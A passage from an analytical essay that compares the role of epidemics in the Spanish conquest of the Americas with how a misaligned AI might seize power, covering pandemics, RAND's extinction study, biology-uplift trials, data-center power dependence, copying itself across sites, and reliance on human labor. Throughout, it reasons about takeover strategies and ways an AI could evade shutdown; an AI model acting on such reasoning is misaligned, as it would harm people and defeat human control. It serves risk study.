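An AI could instead take advantage of a pandemic that arose naturally or that people caused. It would then benefit from the harm without any effort to cause it, as the Spanish did in 1520. Its immunity would also give it an advantage over human conspirators, who would fall ill along with everyone else. The AI could keep working, and people would have more reason to rely on it.

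An AI could not count on a pandemic starting when it would be useful. Suppose that a pandemic severe enough to help has a 1 percent chance of starting in any given year. The chance of one starting within two years, about as long as Cortés needed to take Tenochtitlan, is only about 2 percent. Over 20 years, it rises to $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 percent. An AI could improve its odds by waiting, since software does not age, but in the meantime its developer might replace it with a newer model or discover what it was planning.

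The AI would also need some existing influence or control to gain much from a pandemic, even if it were immune. Cortés was lucky that the epidemic came when it did, but he already had an army and allies nearby. An AI that already ran hospitals, supply chains or government offices could gain a great deal, though much of its power would then come from the people who had put it in charge.

### Extinction is a much higher bar than takeover

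In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

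People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of everyone would leave

$$8.2 \text{ billion} \times 0.0001 = 820{,}000$$

people alive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team still judged pathogens a plausible extinction threat, because an even higher death rate seemed possible in principle. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger.

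The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without humans to support it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But he writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident". This differs greatly from the Americas, where the worst epidemics spread without anyone planning them.

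The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a future AI need not limit itself to the three threats RAND examined. Its stronger objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.013 percent of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed.

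A commenter answered that RAND had deliberately limited its question to techniques that could kill everyone, and that the reply had unfairly changed the standard. This is a fair defense of the study, but it also means the study can't be used to dismiss takeover, which people could survive, as many Aztecs survived the Spanish conquest.

The Rotterdam example makes surrender look easier than it was, though. The Dutch surrendered to a known enemy that had already invaded and could bomb other cities, and they could expect the bombing to stop if they gave up. A disease that is already spreading is a poor threat because surrender does not cure it, and victims cannot surrender to a secret attacker. A disease would work better for an attacker that also controlled the treatment, or that wanted to cause confusion rather than force a surrender.

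So a takeover could succeed with far fewer deaths than RAND considered, and an AI that kept people alive to work for it would have less need to be self-sufficient. The AI would still need access to the physical world, human helpers and secrecy. RAND's scenarios require more than a takeover would, but the study is good evidence that an engineered pandemic would be a major undertaking.

### Evidence from current AI systems

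Most evidence about AI and biological weapons concerns AI systems that help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, a randomized trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

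Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, overestimating both the participants and the models.

AI may still have helped participants, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further on most intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst case. It gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but it used models that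 are now more than a year old.

AI companies now rate their models as more dangerous than those results might suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached the higher threshold, at which an AI could do the work of the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its judgment about the higher threshold much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company released the related Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

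MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the conclusion about the higher threshold rests mostly on tests run by people. In those tests, the models failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on what the testers managed to get out of the models, and a few months of progress could change it.

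In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter asking for a law to require both. The letter calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but warns that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that when its journalists ask AI leaders in private what worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen, though Axios considers this plausible rather than likely. Both the letter and the private fears concern malicious people using AI, not an AI acting for itself.

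### Why helping a novice is a different test

An AI acting for itself would not be limited by what a novice knows how to ask. In the trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer. An AI might also recruit or deceive trained scientists instead of beginners. In these respects, the trial could greatly understate the danger.

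In other respects the study could overstate it. The participants had hands, a laboratory and permission to be there, and they didn't have to hide anything. An AI has no hands, so it would need help from people or companies, and it would have to keep its purpose secret from them and from its own developer. A model with poor strategic judgment would also have trouble planning a long campaign, so the weaknesses MCNAIR describes are more informative about an AI acting alone than the novices' success rates.

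Biological attacks are rare, according to Transformer, partly because people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill and resources. A misaligned AI might have both the motive and the skill, in which case the small number of past attacks would offer little reassurance. Anthropic assesses the danger from a model's own conduct separately, as "alignment risk", and rated it very low for Claude Opus 5, a model it placed at the lower of its two weapons thresholds. A model can therefore be able to help a person make a weapon without showing signs that it would attempt an attack itself.

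## Infrastructure failure and which side it hurts more

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable chose a disease because it would leave the infrastructure Sable needed undamaged. A breakdown of electricity, water, food distribution or communications could hurt an AI as well as people. Software doesn't eat or drink, but it runs on chips that need electricity and cooling at every moment to keep working. Most people can survive without electricity for much longer.

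### How long each side can go without

Data centers have two layers of backup power. Batteries carry the load for 5 to 10 minutes while diesel generators start, according to *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the power grid. The generators then run on fuel stored on site. The industry standard requires 12 hours of fuel, and one very large operator keeps up to 48.

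A cooling failure can do damage even faster. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that 30 seconds without cooling can permanently damage the most densely packed AI chips, though Vertiv sells equipment to prevent this.

| Need | People | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Most can survive without it while water and food last | Minutes on batteries, then about 12 to 48 hours on stored fuel |
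| Cooling | Needed only in extreme heat | Seconds to minutes |
| Water | A few days | Needed continuously where the cooling system evaporates it |
| Food | Weeks | None |
| Communications | Needed to organize, not to survive | Needed to coordinate sites and reach people, not to compute |

An AI would therefore usually stop long before people began to die, but it could start again afterward. A company can save the progress of a training run and resume it later, and a trained model remains on its disks when the power is off. A long outage kills people but only delays an AI. That delay could still decide a contest for control, because an AI that is switched off cannot recruit helpers or respond to its opponents, and people can decide whether to switch it back on.

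### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. Voltage rose quickly and generators in Spain disconnected one after another, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official investigation. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

Trains, elevators, traffic lights and electronic payments stopped at once. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) describes the day from the viewpoint of ESpanix, a Spanish internet exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Hospitals, the water supply and all but one of the main data centers kept working.

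How long phones worked depended on how much backup power each company had. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) found that more than a third of mobile users in Portugal had no service at the worst point. The best-prepared network left about 16 percent of its customers without a signal, and the newest left more than 90 percent.

For the first few hours of the blackout, machines did better than people. Traffic at four large internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then settled at the level of an ordinary night. Hohlfeld explains in *When the Lights Went Out* that millions of people could no longer get online, while the routers and data centers at the core of the network were still running. Later that day, backup generators at one major data center began to fail, which disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

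Fuel was hard to deliver because gas stations had closed and tanker trucks were stuck in traffic. Staff at a small data center in Madrid drained fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned. Police escorted a tanker through the traffic for a public water company. In a longer blackout, an AI data center would compete with waterworks and hospitals for the same tankers, and people would decide which of them got fuel first.

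The grid was fully back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A Spanish data center with the minimum 12 hours of fuel and no deliveries could have been without power for the last four hours, though many areas got power back sooner. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that 55 percent of Spain's supply had returned by 22:55.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate that about 167 more people than expected died in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. The Spanish figure is 3 or 4 deaths per million people, compared with around 300,000 per million in McCaa's estimate for smallpox in Mexico.

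A half-day outage is too short to show what happens when water and food run out. Shreedhar and colleagues list eight grid failures from official investigations, four of which left some customers without power for more than 12 hours. In Texas in February 2021, some people had no power for four days. Since Russia began attacking Ukraine's grid in October 2022, the worst-affected regions have at times had electricity for only a few hours a day, yet Ukraine's government has kept working and its army has kept fighting. A society can evidently defend itself with an unreliable power supply, but none of these cases shows what would happen to a large country that lost all power for months.

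### Power plants built for AI

The largest AI data centers can use as much electricity as a city. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, followed by xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

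Data centers have traditionally drawn power from the grid and kept generators for emergencies. Since 2025, many developers have also planned their own power plants. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 59 projects in the United States that planned about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating by mid-2026, nearly all fueled by natural gas. Developers are building their own plants mainly to save time, because a grid connection can take up to seven years in parts of Virginia.

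Most of the operating capacity belongs to xAI. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69 temporary gas turbines at the company's Southaven plant, rated at about 1,776 megawatts in total. Under the order, 27 of them must stop running by the end of 2026 and the rest during 2027. The plant's permanent power will come from 41 other turbines, which total 1.2 gigawatts according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Supply problems have delayed some of them.

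A plant like this frees a data center from the grid but makes it depend on a steady supply of gas. That supply can fail in the same crisis as the grid, as it did in Texas in 2021, when power stations froze or ran out of fuel. Batteries would not help for long. The ones at Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will store 678 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 339 megawatts, enough for two hours at full output. The turbines also need people to maintain and repair them.

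### When a failure would favor an AI

If a failure cut off power to everyone in a region, including the AI, the AI's data centers would probably stop within a day or two. The AI could not exploit the hardship that followed, so a general failure doesn't meet the condition that the attackers be largely immune. An AI running on another continent could exploit it, but so could a hostile government there. For either of them, the blackout would be a background crisis rather than an advantage like the colonizers' resistance to disease.

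A selective failure would be much more like the Spaniards' advantage. Suppose a storm takes down a region's grid for several weeks, but one data center has its own gas power plant, supplied by an undamaged pipeline. The outage would hurt the region's people and leave the data center largely unaffected. This advantage would be accidental, as the Spaniards' immunity to smallpox was, because the AI did not plan the storm and its developer built the plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

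If the storm came during a takeover attempt, it would also meet the timing condition. The damage to leadership is less certain. Officials would struggle to coordinate once the phones failed, but they would still be alive, and many public buildings have generators. An accidental selective failure could therefore count as an epidemic asymmetry, though a much weaker one than smallpox. If the AI caused the failure itself, the third condition would not hold, and we should treat it as a weapon, like an engineered disease.

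Infrastructure failure would hurt the AI too, even if its own power never failed. Without robots, it would have to reach its human helpers through their phones and computers, most of which would stop working within hours or days.

Other failures would harm computing but hardly affect people. In November 2025, workers at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, did not follow the procedure for draining its cooling towers before freezing weather. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the building overheated, which halted CME Group's financial markets for more than 10 hours.

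Governments can also arrange for data centers to lose power first. A Texas law passed in June 2025 lets the grid operator disconnect customers that use more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under strain, and the largest AI data centers use at least ten times that. An electricity shortage under such a rule would favor the human defenders, much as malaria favored Africans against European invaders.

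A severe solar storm is harder to classify. It disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives electric currents through long conductors such as high-voltage power lines. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. On the ground, the atmosphere shields both people and chips from the storm's radiation, so most of the harm would come from losing power and communications.

In the first few days, a solar storm would probably hurt AI more than people, because data centers have so little backup power. That could change if the storm ruined many large transformers, which can take months or longer to replace, because people would then run short of water and food. How likely such damage is remains uncertain. Solar storms induce the most voltage across long power lines, so a data center beside its own gas plant might keep running if its fuel supply survived. In that case, the storm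 would have caused a selective failure in the AI's favor.

Data centers in orbit would need no power from the ground, but they would have no atmosphere to shield them from a solar storm. SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million computing satellites powered by near-constant sunlight, The Next Web reports. According to Moneywise, the company's prospectus lists solar radiation among the hazards its business faces in space.

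### A few surviving sites

An AI might survive losing most of its data centers. Vox points out that current models run in several data centers, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it could access. Stopping it might then mean shutting down much of the internet. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is "no single plug to pull". If, as Karnofsky assumes, an AI developer could run several hundred million copies of an AI, losing 99 percent of the computing power would still leave enough for several million.

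Having copies at many sites protects an AI less if the sites tend to fail together. If an AI had copies at 20 sites, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that at least one would survive is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. But sites on the same grid do not fail independently, since all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost grid power together. The AI could spread its copies over several continents, so that a blackout like the Iberian one would leave most of them running, but such a blackout would also leave most of humanity unharmed. A failure wide enough to cripple people everywhere would leave an AI far fewer places to survive.

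Any large site that survived would be easy to find. Epoch AI locates data centers partly from satellite images, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that their massive cooling equipment is hard to hide. A site still running at full power in a blacked-out region would be even easier to spot. If the authorities knew that a hostile AI was there, they could cut the site's network connection or stop its fuel deliveries.

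It can be hard to find out who or what caused an infrastructure failure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need. After the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator ruled out cyberterrorism within a day, but the official investigators took almost eleven months to publish their final report. The authorities might also hesitate to isolate a data center that served banks or hospitals, and they could not do it alone if the data center was in another country.

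If defenders could not tell which sites to isolate, they might consider cutting off all of them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a worldwide internet shutdown as one possible response to an AI that had spread around the globe. The defenders would then be causing an infrastructure failure that harmed their own hospitals and supply chains.

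An AI could try to avoid isolation by using small data centers, since Epoch AI finds those under 100 megawatts harder to detect. But with similar chips, a 5-megawatt site could run only about half a percent as many copies of the AI as New Carlisle, and it would still need power, cooling and a network connection.

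## Epidemics that killed the colonizers' workers, and AI dependence on human labor

An AI that kept a data center running through a blackout would still need people to repair the turbines and, eventually, to make new chips. The Spaniards also depended on other people's work, because the gold and land they came for were worth little to them without laborers. The epidemics that helped them conquer the Americas also killed the people they wanted to put to work.

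### The colonizers' labor shortage

The labor shortage began in the Caribbean before Cortés sailed. Estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, but historians agree that few of its people were left by 1520. Lovell blames smallpox, which may have come with Columbus's second voyage in 1493. That date is doubtful, and many historians date the island's first certain smallpox epidemic to the end of 1518, when most of the islanders were already dead. If they are right, many of the deaths came from overwork in the gold mines, hunger and violence, and the Spaniards caused much of their own labor shortage.

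McCaa recounts that within a decade of first contact, Spaniards were raiding nearby islands for slaves. Cortés's expedition officially had the same purpose. His license allowed him only to explore Mexico and bring back captives who could prospect for gold in Cuba, not to conquer or settle Mexico.

The conquest gave the Spaniards millions of new workers, many of whom then died in epidemics. The Crown rewarded many conquistadors with encomiendas, rights to the tribute and labor of particular communities, so an epidemic directly reduced their incomes. Two of the worst epidemics in Mexico began in 1545 and 1576. People called both *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for pestilence, and nobody is certain what the disease was.

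Lovell reproduces the best-known estimates for central Mexico, by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah. They estimated that the Indigenous population fell by 62.5 percent between 1532 and 1548, from 16.8 million to 6.3 million, a period that includes the first cocoliztli. They estimated a fall of about 30 percent between 1568 and 1580, from 2.7 million to 1.9 million, a period that includes most of the second. These figures are at the high end and rest on incomplete records, and other causes also killed people in both periods. If Cook and Borah overestimated every count by the same factor, the percentages would still be right, but their errors may have varied.

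The archaeologist R. Alan Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show Peru's population fell by about 50 percent in about 30 years, partly because of forced labor, hunger and brutality. The decline averaged only 2.3 percent a year, but over a generation it halved the colony's workforce.

### Drafts, resettlement and the slave trade

Officials responded to the shortage by rationing workers. Under Mexico's repartimiento, Indigenous towns had to send a share of their men to Spanish employers in rotation. In the 1570s, Peru's viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, adapted an Inca labor tax called the mita and drafted about a seventh of the adult men in the affected provinces each year for the silver mines of Potosí. Unless officials lowered a town's quota after an epidemic, the survivors had to serve more often. Many ran away instead, which left even fewer people to fill the quota.

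Toledo also moved more than a million people from scattered settlements into planned towns, where officials could more easily count, tax and draft them. Missionaries in northern Mexico similarly gathered people together, and crowding helped disease spread. Lovell cites an estimate by the anthropologist Daniel Reff that the number of converts at the Jesuit missions there fell by more than 90 percent. In 1594 some survivors killed a missionary, Gonzalo de Tapia, because they believed he had infected their communities.

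The African slave trade did the most to free colonizers from their dependence on Indigenous workers. In 1518 the Spanish king licensed the shipment of 4,000 enslaved Africans directly to the Caribbean. Over the next three and a half centuries, slave traders of several nations forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. Many of these captives had survived smallpox as children, so they were less likely than Indigenous workers to die of it. Indigenous people still made up most of the workforce in Mexico and Peru.

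A colonizer whose workers died could buy or seize others from elsewhere. An AI that killed most of humanity would have no other human population to draw on, so it would need machines that could do the work.

An AI without robots would also need its opponents' labor sooner than the colonizers did. Cortés could besiege Tenochtitlan without the labor of the people inside it because his allies fed and supplied him. The loss of workers hurt the Spaniards mainly after they had won. The AI would depend on its opponents' power plants and repair crews from the start.

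### Why killing everyone could destroy the AI

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI anything like today's would destroy itself if it killed all humans, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. AI Impacts estimates that the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires companies spread across the world, some with skills that few others have managed to copy.

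RAND's study likewise concluded that an AI could not cause extinction unless it could keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that after society began to collapse, an AI would still have to reach the remaining survivors. An AI that broke down before then could kill billions of people without causing extinction, so RAND's condition is less reassuring about any one person's survival than about humanity's.

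A capable AI might work out how to run everything itself, but AI Impacts argues that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested, and that people would notice an AI practicing semiconductor manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But people might approve of the practice. Companies already want to automate chip factories and power plants to save money and raise output, so an AI could practice by doing what its owners asked.

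A commenter on the AI Impacts post accepted that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that the post overlooks obvious ways of stretching the time it could manage without them. Chips are a good example. If a sixth of them failed every year, the share still working after ten years would be

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16.$$

If gentler use and better cooling cut losses to 5 percent a year, the share of chips still working after ten years would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. An AI that only wanted to survive could also switch off most of its copies and keep their chips as spares. It could go a long time without making new chips, but it would have to find electricity within a day or two, before its backup fuel ran out.

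### What an AI would have to automate

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for self-sufficiency. An AI population passes if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The test covers the robots, factories and mines as well as the software. An AI with all the necessary skills could still fail because nobody had yet built the robots.

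According to Cotra, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The AI population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. It would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect itself against dangers such as solar storms.

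Losing the workers in some of these jobs would disrupt an AI's operation much sooner than losing those in others. The times below are rough guesses for a large AI data center today.

| Work that people now do | How long the AI could run if nobody did it |
|---|---|
| Supplying fuel and operating power plants | Hours to days |
| Repairing power lines, pumps and cooling systems | Days to months |
| Replacing failed chips from existing stocks | Months to years |
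| Making new chips | Years, while spares last |
| Making the machines that make chips and robots | Years to decades |

Survival is therefore easier than self-sufficiency. An AI with robots good enough for the first three rows could outlive humanity by years and might use that time to learn the rest.

Nobody has counted how many people AI needs now. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses tens of millions. Lee can imagine an AI making all the decisions and directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would still need a great many people. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the job that machines can't. Cotra thinks millions of robots could plausibly operate with thousands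 of human helpers. At that point, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would be very important to a takeover.

### Robots and forecasts

Factories worldwide use several million robots, most built to repeat a narrow set of movements. Fully replacing human workers would require machines that could handle unfamiliar jobs. Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she and Lee agree that these are not yet very useful.

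They disagree about the reason. Cotra mainly blames the robots' brains, which are improving quickly, while Lee mainly blames their bodies. He points out that human hands are full of touch sensors and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee is cautious partly because he saw sidewalk delivery robots from a company called Starship working well six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He expects that once somebody has a robot as capable as a person, producing 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

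Some arithmetic shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 adequate robots this year and double their output every year. After $n$ years they will have made

$$10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1)$$

robots, which passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Needing ten times as many robots adds only three years. Doubling output every two years instead would delay the first 100 million to about the twenty-fifth year. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the number of robots required. But the formula counts every robot ever made, so it is useful only if most of them still work, which is Lee's point about repairs. It also assumes that this year's robots are good enough to count, and Lee denies that they are.

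Even with enough robots, an AI would need to know how to use them. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. So much of the knowledge is in people's heads, he argues, such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on such work before any takeover, since chip production is already too slow for them, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where automation could be very profitable, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers they depend on, which may have little reason to automate everything. She expects general-purpose robots to fill that gap.

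In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on November 27. Their forecasts and those of Cotra and Lee differ widely, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
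| Cotra | AI could sustain itself without people | More likely than not by 2036, possibly within five years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Lee | AI could sustain itself without people | Median of 50 years, less than 10 percent within 20, perhaps never |

Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is for an AI that could do all the research at an AI company. Such an AI would still need people to run the power stations, so 2027 is not his date for the end of dependence on human workers. He expects progress to speed up greatly from that point, which would bring the end of that dependence closer. Erdil puts the chance of AIs better than any human expert arriving before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent.

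Erdil's 2040 forecast is notable because Erdil used to be much more skeptical. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work, which needs no robots, to take about 30 years. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An AI without people would also have to do much harder jobs, such as repairing a high-voltage line in a storm.

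### The order of events in *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed takeover story, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and four colleagues, 2025), accounts for an AI's dependence on human workers. In its "race" ending, an American AI called Agent-5 could attempt an open coup at the end of 2027 but holds back because people could probably still switch it off. It gives officials good advice and gains their trust. The story describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

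People then build the robot economy themselves. During 2028, large numbers of workers who have lost their jobs to AI take high-paying work in special economic zones. Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Lee's picture of workers with earpieces. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs merge into a single successor, and people realize that they are obsolete. Because humans are in the way of its expansion, the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones find the survivors.

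In a short summary by the AI Futures Project, the attack also comes once the AI has built enough robots. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because it would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

The schedule in *AI 2027* is very fast. In about a year, the AI reaches a million robots a month, which is 1,200 times the 10,000 a year in the earlier calculation, or a little over ten doublings. *AI 2027* compares this to the conversion of car factories during the Second World War, sped up by superintelligent managers. Alexander describes the whole scenario as something like the fast end of what the team expected, and most of its members thought events would probably come later. *AI 2040*, a newer AI Futures Project scenario that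 recommends a policy rather than predicting one, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not act, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

*AI 2027* uses the heading "Takeover" only for 2030, but its AI has effectively won two and a half years before the disease appears. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan while the war was undecided, whereas the disease in *AI 2027* kills people who have already lost, so it fails the condition that the harm come before or during the contest. A disease would not help an AI gain control if the AI had to wait for its robots before releasing it.

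### Ruling the workers

The AI in that story takes control while people are still doing nearly all the physical work. Spain likewise depended on Indigenous workers throughout the roughly three centuries it ruled Mexico and Peru. Dependence on workers gives an AI a good reason not to kill everyone but only a weak reason not to seize power. Cotra makes the same distinction, and thinks an AI could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people continued to do key physical tasks.

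*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in control would also have no need to hurry. It could rule people for as long as it needed them while it built their replacements. Its dependence on human labor would then only delay extinction, though a long delay would give people more chances to regain control.

An AI could also use a disease that killed only some people, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but it would have trouble sparing the workers it needed. If AI depends on 30 million people and a disease kills 30 percent of everyone, as smallpox may have done in Mexico, about 9 million of them will die. Many others will be ill, or at home nursing their families. An AI that controlled a vaccine could protect its essential workers first, but vaccinating 30 million people before an outbreak would be hard to hide.

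Workers whom an AI cannot replace have some power over it, since they can refuse to work. To use that power, they would have to know they were working for an AI and agree to stop together. Indigenous workers knew whom they were working for, and some fled or rebelled, but Spanish officials still filled the mines with forced labor. An AI might not need force if it paid well and its workers thought it was an ordinary employer. The workers' power would also shrink as robots took over more jobs, and could be nearly gone long before they replaced the last human worker.

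The argument from dependence also holds only if the AI thinks ahead. Colonizers often didn't, or had little reason to. An encomendero (the holder of an encomienda) who worked people to death kept all the gold they had dug, while every Spaniard in the colony shared the loss of workers. Several competing AIs could have the same incentive. AI Impacts grants that an AI might not care about the distant future at all, but points out that such an AI would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

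Many Spaniards saw that they were losing their workforce, and the Crown passed laws to limit the abuse of Indigenous laborers. But foresight and a strong interest in keeping those laborers alive were not enough, because the Spaniards had no means of stopping smallpox or cocoliztli. An AI that released a disease meant to kill a tenth of humanity could also badly misjudge how many people it would kill, and it could not reverse those deaths even if it needed the workers.

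## Shared software as a counterpart to shared immune weakness

Cocoliztli and smallpox killed workers whom the Spaniards needed, and an AI that released a disease would risk killing workers it needed too. An AI that exploited a flaw in widely used software could shut down banks, hospitals and government offices without killing the people who repair the power lines it depends on. If those institutions all ran the same software, one flaw could disable all of them, much as one virus could infect almost anyone in Tenochtitlan. A closer biological parallel may be Francis Black's suggestion that the epidemics were worse because Indigenous Americans had unusually similar immune systems.

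### Black's hypothesis

Black published the idea in 1992. He thought the immune genes of Indigenous Americans worked well enough but came in too few versions. In a passage Jones quotes, Black blamed "limited genetic diversity, not 'bad genes'".

These genes encode HLA molecules, which carry fragments of protein to the surface of a cell. Immune cells inspect the fragments and attack if they recognize one as foreign. HLA genes are among the most variable in the human genome, so two strangers usually display different fragments of the same virus. A virus that has adapted to one person's HLA molecules therefore has an advantage only in people with similar HLA genes.

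McCaa cites a figure suggesting that Indigenous Americans may have only 1/64th of the HLA diversity of Africans or Europeans. Suppose that one population has 640 equally common combinations of HLA genes and another has 10. The chance that a virus's next host has the same combination as its current one is 1 in 640 in the first population and 1 in 10 in the second. This disadvantage would have added to the lack of acquired immunity, which by itself left everyone in Mexico vulnerable to infection in 1520.

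Jones considers the hypothesis a plausible but speculative account of what happened in the Americas. One difficulty is that the estimates of diversity come from living people, whose ancestors survived the epidemics. In *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population*, Lindo, Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues (2016) looked for older evidence by comparing the protein-coding DNA of 25 people who lived around Prince Rupert Harbour in British Columbia, most of them between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, with that of 25 living Tsimshian people from the same area.

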